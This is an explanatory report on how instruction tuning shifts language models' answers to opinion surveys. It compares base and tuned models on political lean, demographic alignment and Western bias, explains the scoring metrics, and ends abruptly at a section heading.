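# How Instruction Tuning Changes the Opinions Language Models Give in Surveys

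## What is being compared when a base model and its tuned version answer a survey?

Large language models are programs that produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Researchers survey these models by giving them multiple-choice questions that a polling organisation once put to thousands of people, then comparing the models' answers with the people's. The assistants that most users meet, such as ChatGPT, start as base models, which come out of the first and longest stage of training. Developers then train them further on examples of helpful replies and on ratings of replies. This further training may have changed the answers to questions about abortion or gun laws, which have no correct answer, so researchers put the same questions to a model from before the further training and to one from after it. What the comparison measures depends on which two models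 the researchers choose, which people's answers they use, how they get an answer from each model, and how they calculate the closeness between the models' answers and the people's.

### From text predictor to assistant

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing models that have had only the first stage of training, describes how models are usually trained. In that stage, called pretraining, a developer feeds the model a very large body of text, much of it web pages, and adjusts the model to give as much probability as possible to each token, given the tokens before it. The result is called a base model.

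A base model continues text. The likeliest continuation of a question is often an answer, but answering was not the goal of the model's training. Chan and colleagues mention textbooks that print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that has picked up this pattern can continue a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because...". Their complaint concerns reasoning tests, where it seems unfair to mark a continuation as an error if it was never an attempt to answer. The complaint has less force for opinion questions, which have no correct answer. A base model's probabilities over the options of a poll question are something like a forecast of how the page would continue. Because that forecast is built from many writers, it may be sensible to compare it with a population, but it would be a mistake to read it as one speaker's reply.

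Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Chan and colleagues call instruction tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with the responses the model should give. Special markers, together called a chat template, show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Only the response tokens count towards the training error, so the model is trained to write responses but not the instructions.

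In preference tuning, each training item contains an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferences come from human raters or other models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, first fits a separate model to the ratings, then trains the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Some developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Post-training refers to all training after the base model, and a tuned model is a base model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and usually preference tuning.

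Developers save copies of a model's weights, the numbers it computes with, during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, can be run as a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the checkpoints and training data from every stage. The institute pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material (midtraining), then on long documents. From the 7-billion-parameter base, it made an Instruct model for short, direct replies and a Think model that reasons at length before replying, both through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It also made RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base. "The tuned version of Olmo 3 7B" could therefore mean any of seven or more models, so researchers have to state which one they polled.

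It has also become less clear what counts as a base model. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), it can't be ruled out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained partly on the output of other language models, while OpenAI's older davinci-002 is relatively free of such text. *It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, with models that learn to follow instructions and use answer formats from a synthetic pretraining corpus and need no second training stage. Two comparison models of 600 million parameters, pretrained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, gave no valid multiple-choice answers until after post-training. If a base model has already had some assistant training, comparing it with its tuned version will probably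 understate the effect of such training.

### Which pairs can outsiders test?

To attribute a difference to post-training, a researcher needs to compare a base model with a tuned model made from it. The study that set the pattern for this field, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), did not quite have such a pair. It polled nine commercial models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and classed four of them as base models. Its best-known contrast is between OpenAI's base model davinci and the tuned text-davinci-003. According to the appendix, however, text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on another model, code-davinci-002. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences that predate the tuning. AI21's j1-grande and j1-grande-v2-beta were a closer match, although Santurkar and colleagues could not rule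 out that j1-grande had also had some instruction tuning.

Nobody can now rerun the OpenAI half of that study. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci and text-davinci-003. The base models that replaced them, babbage-002 and davinci-002, "are not trained with instruction following", according to OpenAI's *babbage-002* page. Their shutdown date was 28 September 2026, and by November OpenAI no longer listed either among its coming retirements.

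That leaves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta released Llama 3.1 in base and tuned versions of up to 405 billion parameters. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of how post-training changes models' judgments of texts, used pairs of base and tuned models from four developers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several model families that have checkpoints between the base model and the finished assistant.

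| Base model | Tuned checkpoints that outsiders can run |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, final Instruct |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct and Think lines, each with SFT, DPO and final; RL-Zero |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3, made by the Allen Institute: SFT, DPO, final |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr, made by Hugging Face: SFT, final |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | final |
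| Qwen3 8B and 14B | final |

Some tuned models have no public base version to compare them with. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is true of Qwen3 32B, one of the stronger open models of its size in 2025. The base versions of frontier models are also unavailable. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) polled three matched pairs of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they say they do not know whether their results would hold at the scale of frontier models.

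### The human side

Most of the human answers come from three surveys. One is the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults surveyed by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew picks the members at random and accepts no volunteers. It recruited the first members through a telephone survey in 2014, and since 2018 it has sent invitations to a random sample of postal addresses. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions, from 15 of the panel's polls, which ran between 2017 and 2021 with roughly 2,500 to 10,000 respondents each. The topics range from guns and abortion to trust in a spouse with money. Because Pew records details such as each respondent's party, income and religion, the researchers could calculate an answer distribution, the share of answers on each option, for the whole sample and for 60 demographic groups. They used Pew's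 weights to correct for people the sample missed. They also reworded questions that relied on an earlier one and left out those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

For other countries, researchers can use Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys, which cover politics, media, religion and similar subjects, and the World Values Survey, an international project that tracks people's beliefs over time. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 2,203 questions from the Pew surveys with 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. One question asks whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. For each country, they calculated the share of respondents who chose each option, and they acknowledge that a national average hides disagreement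 within the country. They polled one tuned model from Anthropic and no base model, so later work can use their dataset and method, but their results don't show how tuning changes a model's answers.

Human survey answers also reflect opinion at the time of the survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a Pew poll from September 2019 and models whose training text runs to 2024 or 2025, and opinion changed in between. The mismatch affects base and tuned models alike, so it weakens claims about how well a model matches people more than it weakens claims about what post-training changed.

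### Getting an answer out of a model

The standard method, from Santurkar and colleagues, measures the probability a model assigns to each answer option, without having the model write anything. For example, one Pew question is about how well people understand what companies do with their data, and its options are "A great deal", "Some", "Very little", "Nothing" and "Refused". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

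1. The researcher prints the question with the options lettered A to E, in the survey's own order, and stops where the answer should come.
2. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher keeps those of the five letters, say 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, and ignores the rest.
3. The researcher drops E, the refusal, because it has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Nothing", and reports it separately.
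4. The researcher divides each remaining number by their sum, 0.40. The result, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, is the model's answer distribution.

One pass through the model gives the whole distribution, so the method takes little compute and has no sampling noise. But in this example, 59% of the model's probability lay on tokens other than the option letters, which the percentages from step 4 don't show. Santurkar and colleagues found that their models put at least 30% of their probability on the answer letters on average, with tuned models notably higher. A base model's reported percentages can therefore be based on only about a third of its probability. Laubrock set 30% as a minimum and excluded conditions below it from the main statistical comparisons. In one of Laubrock's experiments, on whether negated statements were true, two Gemma 3 base models reached only 18% and 25%.

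Dropping the refusals also leaves a sizeable difference between a base and a tuned model out of the scores that compare opinions. In Santurkar and colleagues' data, davinci gave refusing a probability of 13.7% and text-davinci-003 gave it 2.0%, compared with 1.5% for human respondents. Some probabilities had to be estimated, because OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens and AI21's only 10. When an answer letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had.

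The alternative to multiple choice is to let the model write its answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this for their main results, showing no options because models can favour one for its letter or its place in the list. Each base model got the start of an interview transcript and continued the participant's line, 100 times per question. A second language model then matched each reply to one of Pew's options or discarded it. Between 79% and 87% of the base models' replies were usable, depending on the model. The sorting model agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time on a sample of 200, which is tolerable but leaves a lot of noise. Written answers are closer to what users see. Researchers disagree about whether multiple-choice results carry over to them, and Santurkar and colleagues themselves cautioned that they may not.

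With either method, the researcher has to decide whether to give both models the same prompt. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave their tuned models a system instruction rather than a transcript to continue. It told them to simulate a survey participant and, when no demographic group was specified, to reflect the full range of American opinion. This suits each model's prompt to its training, but the difference in answers then mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the prompt. Laubrock treats only comparisons on an identical plain-text prompt as clean and marks those between a plain prompt and a chat template as confounded. An identical prompt isolates what the training did to the weights, but hardly anyone uses an assistant without its chat template. Giving each model its own kind of prompt is closer to comparing the two models as people use them.

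### Turning closeness into a number

Santurkar and colleagues score the closeness of two answer distributions with the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD). Number the options 1 to N in order and picture each distribution as piles of sand on those positions. WD is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. For ordered options there is a shortcut: add up each distribution from the first option onwards, take the gap between the two running totals after each option but the last, and sum the gaps. The largest possible value is N − 1, with all the sand at opposite ends. The group match score is

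score = 1 − WD/(N − 1), averaged over all questions,

so 1 is a perfect match and 0 the worst possible. When the last option is a hedge such as "Neither", it gets the average position of the others.

They chose this distance because it respects the order of the options. Suppose every human answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "A fair amount" scores 0.67, and a model that always answers "Not at all" scores 0. Measures that ignore order treat the two models as equally wrong. Several other quantities turn up in this literature:

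- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, option by option, and ignores order.
- Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It also ignores order, and Durmus and colleagues use 1 minus this distance as their similarity.
- Entropy describes a single distribution: the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, which is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 2 bits when they spread evenly over four.

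For example, on a question with four ordered options, humans might split 30/30/20/20, while a base model spreads its probability evenly and a tuned model puts nearly all of it on the first option.

| | Answers (%) | Group match score | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30/30/20/20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Base model | 25/25/25/25 | 0.933 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.00 |
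| Tuned model | 99/1/0/0 | 0.570 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The base model's running totals are 25, 50 and 75 percent, and the humans' are 30, 60 and 80 percent. The gaps sum to 0.20, so the base model scores 1 − 0.20/3 = 0.933. The tuned model's gaps are 0.69, 0.40 and 0.20, which sum to 1.29, so it scores 1 − 1.29/3 = 0.570.

The base model in this example could be a program that was never trained on any text. It scores 0.933 because its answers are spread across the options, as people's are. A model that gives the same answer every time can score at most 0.70, by always choosing the second option. So a fall in the score after tuning may be very weak evidence of whose views the model has moved towards.

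Real data show the same problem. Grief-Albert and colleagues included an even spread as a reference on their 59 four-option questions. When their results are converted to the group match score and averaged over the general public and six demographic groups, the even spread scores 0.81. Their three tuned models, answering in writing, scored between 0.77 and 0.81, and the three base models about 0.85 or 0.86. The base models score higher than the even spread, but by a smaller margin than their lead over the tuned models would suggest, and on total variation they do roughly as well as the even spread. A base model's high score is therefore hard to interpret without the even spread's score on the same questions.

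### What can "opinion shift" mean?

A change in a model's opinions can mean at least three things. The model can favour a different option. If its answers across a four-point scale go from 40/30/20/10 percent to 10/20/30/40, it now favours the opposite end of the scale, but the entropy is the same. Its answers can also become more concentrated. A model that goes from 40/30/20/10 to 97/1/1/1 still favours the same option but has lost nearly all its spread. Finally, the human group whose answers are closest to the model's can change, and claims that a model "became more liberal" are usually based on this kind of change.

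The nearest group is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose the public in the worked example consists of two groups of equal size, one answering 40/30/20/10 and the other 20/30/20/30. The evenly spread base model scores 0.83 with the first group and 0.97 with the second, while the tuned model scores 0.67 and 0.47. Tuning changes the model's nearest group from the second to the first, even though the tuned model matches the first group less well than the base model did. The base model was close to the second group only because that group's answers are more evenly spread, not because it had learned anything about their views.

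## Do tuned models answer more like liberal and educated Americans?

The common claim that tuning moves models towards liberal, educated and well-off Americans comes from the Pew comparison by Santurkar and colleagues. In their scores, liberals become the closest ideological group after tuning, although text-davinci-003 matches them less well than davinci did. Later researchers have used political orientation tests, mock elections, politicians' vocabulary and other surveys, and most have found that tuned models are to the left of base models, at least on average. They disagree about where the base models stood. There is much less evidence on education and income than on politics.

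### What changed in the Pew scores

The table gives the group match scores of davinci (base) and text-davinci-003 (tuned).

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Republican | 0.769 | 0.679 | −0.090 |
| Democrat | 0.781 | 0.718 | −0.063 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
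| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | −0.093 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 | −0.046 |

Every group's score is lower for text-davinci-003 than for davinci. The tuned model's highest score, 0.721 with liberals, is below davinci's lowest, 0.752 with Orthodox Christians. So text-davinci-003 answers less like liberals than davinci did, but the drop is about twice as large for the very conservative as for liberals.

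The order of the groups changed. Davinci matched people who had not finished high school better than postgraduates, and people on low incomes better than people on high ones. Text-davinci-003, the tuned model, reversed both orders. On ideology, davinci matched moderates best, and its scores for liberals and the very conservative were within 0.002 of each other. The tuned model matched liberals best, with a score 0.060 higher than for the very conservative. Davinci already matched Democrats slightly better than Republicans, and tuning widened that gap from 0.012 to 0.039. Atheists rose from second-lowest of the twelve religious groups to second-highest.

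These gaps are small compared with the difference between the models and the public. Each of the 60 groups matched the US population as a whole better than any of the nine models did. Most of the models matched the population about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

Some of the change in how groups rank could come from tuned models giving less varied answers. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. If poorer or less educated respondents vary more in their answers than others do, that alone could move them down the ranking. Santurkar and colleagues also sharpened each political group's answers until nearly all of them fell on the group's most common option, then compared the models with these sharpened answers on contentious topics. Text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates.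 This seems to be better evidence of a liberal direction than the main scores, because the comparison no longer lowers a model's score for giving unvaried answers. But the check covers only political groups, so the education and income results lack the same support.

The lean also showed up when the researchers asked for a particular group's views. On 500 questions that often divide the groups, they described each group to the model in three ways and kept whichever description worked best for each question. Davinci matched conservatives better than liberals (0.845 against 0.828), while text-davinci-003 matched liberals better (0.773 against 0.748).

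### Which models show the shift?

Davinci and text-davinci-003 are not a matched pair, so it helps to look at the other models in the study. In the next table, a positive number means the model matches the first group better than the second.

| Model | Liberal minus very conservative | Democrat minus Republican | Postgraduate minus less than high school | $100,000 or more minus under $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
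| ada (base) | −0.013 | −0.001 | −0.035 | −0.026 |
| text-ada-001 | −0.006 | −0.009 | −0.015 | −0.011 |
| davinci (base) | +0.002 | +0.012 | −0.026 | −0.024 |
| text-davinci-001 | +0.018 | +0.011 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 | +0.033 | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | +0.060 | +0.039 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| j1-grande (AI21, classed as base) | −0.019 | −0.005 | −0.039 | −0.031 |
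| j1-grande-v2-beta | +0.010 | +0.019 | −0.023 | −0.023 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's tuned models as a group that is closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The description fits text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the two models derived from code-davinci-002, but it fits the others poorly. Text-davinci-001 is probably the closest to a tuned version of davinci. It has the same 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on demonstrations written by people, though the paper does not name its base model. Its party gap is the same as davinci's. Davinci matches poorer and less educated groups better than richer and more educated ones, and text-davinci-001 does too, but only barely. The small text-ada-001 also matches conservatives, the poor and the less educated slightly better.

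AI21's two models are the closest thing in the study to a matched pair. Santurkar and colleagues report that the tuned one behaved much like the base models, which is true of education and income. On party, however, the base model matched Republicans slightly better (0.797, against 0.792 for Democrats), while the tuned model matched Democrats better (0.795, against 0.776 for Republicans). This shift was similar to OpenAI's but smaller, and it did not hold up when the researchers shuffled the answer options as a robustness check. The tuned AI21 model then matched Republicans better by 0.011, and the base model matched the two parties almost equally. OpenAI's gap grew in the same check, with text-davinci-003 matching Democrats better by 0.047 and davinci matching Republicans better by 0.003. The AI21 shift is therefore too fragile to count for or against the claim, but the OpenAI shift does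 not depend on the survey's order of options.

Even text-davinci-003 was not liberal on every subject. On religion, both it and text-davinci-002 answered most like conservatives. For each demographic trait, the group that best matched text-davinci-003 overall was also its best match on only 57.5% of topics, on average. The figure for davinci was similar, at 56.2%, so tuning did not make the model's views consistent across topics, although better-educated groups were the best match on most of them.

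The lean has persisted in newer models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) ran almost the same set of Pew questions on GPT-4.1, a tuned OpenAI model from 2025. The model scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a gap of 0.047, which is slightly wider than text-davinci-003's. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap came from tuning.

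### Where do base models start?

Researchers had reported left-leaning answers from tuned models before the Pew study. In 2022, Perez and colleagues asked models about contentious statements that language models had written. According to Santurkar and colleagues, Perez's team found that models trained on human feedback often took left-leaning and pro-environmental positions. These answers show a shift from the base model only if the base model answers differently, and a base model's politics are hard to determine.

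Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests, most of them popular web quizzes, to 24 tuned models and to 5 base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. The tuned models scored left of centre on almost all the tests. On the Political Compass, they averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis, both of which run from −10 to 10. The Nolan Test was the clear exception and classed most of the models as centrists.

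The base models scored close to the centre, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a dummy test-taker that picked its answers at random. A central score can come from moderate answers or from left and right answers that cancel out, and Rozado thinks the base models' answers cancelled out. About 42% of their responses contained no usable answer, and Rozado calls this part of the study inconclusive. The central scores therefore do not show that pretraining leaves a model politically neutral.

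A follow-up with 20 tuned and 6 base models, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, relied less on tests and more on what the models wrote:

- For vocabulary, Rozado collected 2,000 two-word phrases that one party uses in Congress far more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "tax increases" for Republicans, and measured which party's usage each model's text resembled.
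- For policy, GPT-4o mini labelled the models' recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- For sentiment, GPT-4o mini rated how favourably each model wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

Base models leaned left on all three measures, but generally much less than tuned models. On three orientation tests they again scored near the centre, even after Rozado showed them neutral questions with answers. When Rozado combined the four results into one index, every base model was less skewed than every tuned model.

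The mild lean is harder to explain by random answering, because there is no obvious reason for incoherent text to lean Democratic. But Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case almost any text would look a little Democratic. The centre of GPT-4o mini's ratings may not be neutral either, because the model is itself tuned and the larger GPT-4o was among the most left-leaning in the study. Incoherent writing would also weaken whatever lean a base model has, which could explain some of the gap between base and tuned models.

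The training data gives some reason to expect a small lean to the left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified about 300,000 documents sampled from the pretraining data of Olmo 2 13B. It labeled 4.2% as left-leaning, 1.5% as right-leaning and the rest as neutral.

A base model's position also moves with the wording of the question. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Only a Little to the Left*, using 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, a closely related European questionnaire and the Political Compass. They had GPT-4 paraphrase each statement and also rewrite it to express the opposite side's view. They combined these three versions with ten ways of asking for a response, which made 30 variations of each statement. They put every variation to 11 models three times and collected 88,110 responses, most of them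 free text. A trained classifier then marked each one as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

To calculate their score, they take the share of responses that agree with each side's statements and subtract the share that disagree. They then subtract the left's result from the right's and halve the difference, so −1 is fully left and +1 fully right. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its results are 0.5 for the left and −0.1 for the right, so its score is (−0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.3. A model that agrees with 80% of all statements on each side and disagrees with the other 20% gets 0.6 for both sides and scores 0 overall. This keeps a habit of agreeing from being counted as a political view, but it also gives the same score of 0 to a centrist model, one that agrees with everything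 and one that answers at random.

Faulborn and colleagues tested four base models and their tuned versions: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, and the 7B and 13B sizes of Llama 2. All the base models scored around zero, and tuning moved all three families clearly to the left, though even the most left-leaning tuned models got only about halfway to the extreme. Tuned models stayed on the left whatever the prompt wording, but the base models' scores depended on it. The base Llama 2 7B came out moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt began "Please respond to the provided statement". A researcher who used only one of these prompts could therefore have reported a large shift to the left or a small one.

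*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found a similar contrast in questions about countries instead of parties. Six of seven base models were close to neutral, but their post-trained versions were not.

### Candidates and survey votes

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, who were then the presumptive nominees for the 2024 US presidential election. They ran each model 100 times, swapped the order of the names in half the runs, and wrote the prompt so that models would not refuse. Of 18 tuned models, 16 chose Biden every time. Three of the 18 had a public base version that the researchers also tested:

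| Model | Base: Biden–Trump | Tuned: Biden–Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85–15 | 100–0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47–53 | 100–0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 100–0 | 100–0 |

This is weaker evidence of a shift than it looks. Qwen did not change. Llama already favoured Biden, and all 15 of its votes for Trump came when Trump's name was first, so tuning may only have removed a sensitivity to order. Only Mixtral's favourite changed, from a split that could easily be chance to a unanimous vote. A model that leans only slightly towards Biden will vote for him all 100 times if its answers no longer vary, because the question has two options and no way to express a weak preference.

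In a more informative part of their study, Potter and colleagues asked models about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics. They replaced the candidates' names in the replies with letters, then scored the tone of each reply with a dictionary of positive and negative words. Both base and tuned models gave more positive replies about Biden's policies than about Trump's, but the difference was larger in the tuned models. When the question asked what the policies were, the difference was 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the tuned ones. It grew from 0.070 to 0.159 for questions about the policies' benefits and from 0.012 to 0.117 for questions about their harms. Tuning therefore increased a lean that the base models already had, which agrees with the milder lean that Rozado found in base models' writing. Counting words is a crude method, but it does not force a choice or depend on another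 model's judgement.

The main study in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scale as US voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. For the voters, the researchers used the Cooperative Election Study, which interviews about 60,000 people around each national election, and they told the models to answer as a US voter. In an exploratory analysis of the 2022 questions, they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. With tuning, the share of conservative answers fell from 37% to 20% for Falcon 3, from 26% to 17% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 46% to 20% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

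The base models are up to 20 points apart, but the three tuned models are within three points of one another, so tuning seems to have made the models more alike. These figures are totals over many issues, however, and Aldahoul and colleagues warn against treating such totals as a general ideology. In their main results, a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on some issues and to the right of strong Republicans on others. They attribute many models' moderate overall scores to such opposing positions cancelling out.

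### Does the lean hold when the model sees a person's other answers?

All the studies so far ask a model for its view with little or no context, which suits a tuned model much better than a base one. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) devised a task called Questionnaire Modeling, which puts the two on closer to equal terms.

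1. The researchers take one respondent's yes-or-no answers to 60 political questions and print them as a finished part of a questionnaire.
2. They add a target question and record the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", rescaled to sum to one.
3. They repeat this for every respondent and average the probability of "yes".
4. They subtract the share of respondents who really answered "yes". The difference is the model's bias on that question.

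The respondents were 192 politicians elected to the Swiss parliament in 2023, who had filled in a questionnaire for Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. The seven target questions covered subjects such as the free market, crime and state security. Without the 60 answers, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most likely next words. With them, the Llama base models concentrated their probability on those two words, and the results depended less on how the target question was phrased.

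On most questions, tuning had a small or moderate effect. The largest reversal was on the statement that a child is best off when one parent stays at home full-time. About 30% of the politicians agreed. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B predicted about 51% and the tuned version about 3%, and the 8B pair showed a similar swing. Both tuned versions also underestimated support for punishing criminals over reintegrating them, by 26 points for the 8B model and 19 for the 70B, while the base versions were within 4 points. These are moves in a liberal direction. On the statement that the innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures, however, tuning raised the 8B model's overestimate of agreement from 12 points to 32, which most people would call a move to the right. When Haller and colleagues arranged all the results on a liberal–conservative axis, only GPT-3.5 had a consistent lean,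 which was liberal. The Llama and OLMo models had no systematic lean before or after tuning.

This is the most direct evidence against a general shift to the left, but it is limited because it covers only seven questions and Swiss members of parliament rather than the US public. OLMo's results are weak evidence about politics, because its base version answered "no" to every question and its tuned version to nearly all of them. More importantly, the method gives a model a person's political profile and measures how far its predictions stray from it. Tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in predicting individual answers from 55% to 84%. A model that follows a stated profile closely could still lean left when given none, and Haller and colleagues make this point about the larger models.

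A later study of tuned models supports that reading. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 75 Smartvote questions to 66 tuned models without giving them anyone's answers, and compared their responses with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The models leaned left. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. These models agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right, Die Mitte and the FDP, and less with the Social Democrats and the Greens. A left lean on general policy questions therefore need not carry over to concrete proposals, even in the same country. Two of the models voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. The study included no base models, so it cannot show what tuning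 did.

### Neutral answers in newer models

The Pew format makes a model choose a side, or at least a point on a scale. Newer tuned models often stay neutral when the format allows it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested political stances with material from politicians' social media posts and allowed neutral answers. Tuning raised the share of neutral answers in all three matched pairs: from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. The study suggests that developers may have tuned their models towards political neutrality.

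The same study measured how consistent each model's stance was across different prompts. Tuning raised this consistency for Llama, from 56.9% to 61.7%, but lowered it for Gemma, from 60.8% to 49.5%, and slightly for Qwen, from 56.5% to 54.2%. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, Qwen's consistency also rose, from 63.0% to 70.3%. A tuned model may therefore take sides less often but be more predictable when it does. Counting only liberal and conservative answers would show the greater predictability but hide the drop in how often the model takes sides.

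*The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined the internal activity of one base model and its tuned version. Researchers can identify directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a kind of content, such as progressive advocacy or anti-Biden rhetoric, and strengthen them while the model writes. With a prompt about diversity programmes, strengthening the anti-Biden direction made the base model dismissive, and strengthening the progressive one turned its text into advocacy. The tuned model wrote balanced text in both cases. With a prompt about cooking steak, both models gave much the same advice whichever direction the researchers strengthened. The paper interprets these results to mean that the partisan content is still inside the tuned model, covered by a neutral manner. One pair is weak evidence for a general claim, and the results would also fit a tuned model that makes less use of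 those directions. Under either explanation, a tuned model that writes balanced text could still lean to one side when the format requires an answer.

### Could tuning move a model to the right?

Tuning does not have to make a model's answers more liberal. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on answers to Pew questions and varied whose answers they used. For party, they took 200 questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another, and made eleven training sets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same for education with 156 questions and for religion with 104.

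A trained model's score is the number of questions on which it gave one group's majority answer, divided by the number on which it gave either group's. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers would score 0.7 if it copied its training set. But on questions whose content the training had covered, every model exaggerated the majority in its data, whether the groups were defined by party, education or religion. In one series, which used only supervised fine-tuning of Llama, the Democratic score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the mixture of answers in the data. The preference also spread, less strongly, to questions the training had not covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture in the data.

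So a modest liberal majority in the tuning data could produce a larger liberal lean in the answers, and a conservative majority would do the reverse. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* classed 1.5% of Olmo 2 13B's supervised fine-tuning examples as left-leaning and 0.12% as right-leaning, a ratio of about twelve to one, compared with less than three to one in its pretraining data. But Liu and colleagues trained their models only on opinion questions, so it is unclear how strong the exaggeration would be with ordinary tuning data, where more than 98% of the examples have no political slant.

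## Do tuned models answer more like people in Western countries?

Most of the studies so far compared models with groups inside the United States. Durmus and colleagues compared a model with whole countries, using GlobalOpinionQA, their dataset of 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys. They asked the model each question as the survey worded it, without naming a country. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

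Even the countries whose answers were closest to the model's could differ widely from it on a given question. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans chose it, as did 49% of people in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

Durmus and colleagues polled only a tuned model, and its answers could have been just as Western before tuning. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and the people who rated its responses during tuning were mainly North Americans. Tuning could also have made its answers less Western, because some of the principles Anthropic used encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the US. In a footnote, Durmus and colleagues say they also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. They give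 no figures and don't say whether the comparison included a model with no RLHF.

### Before and after tuning

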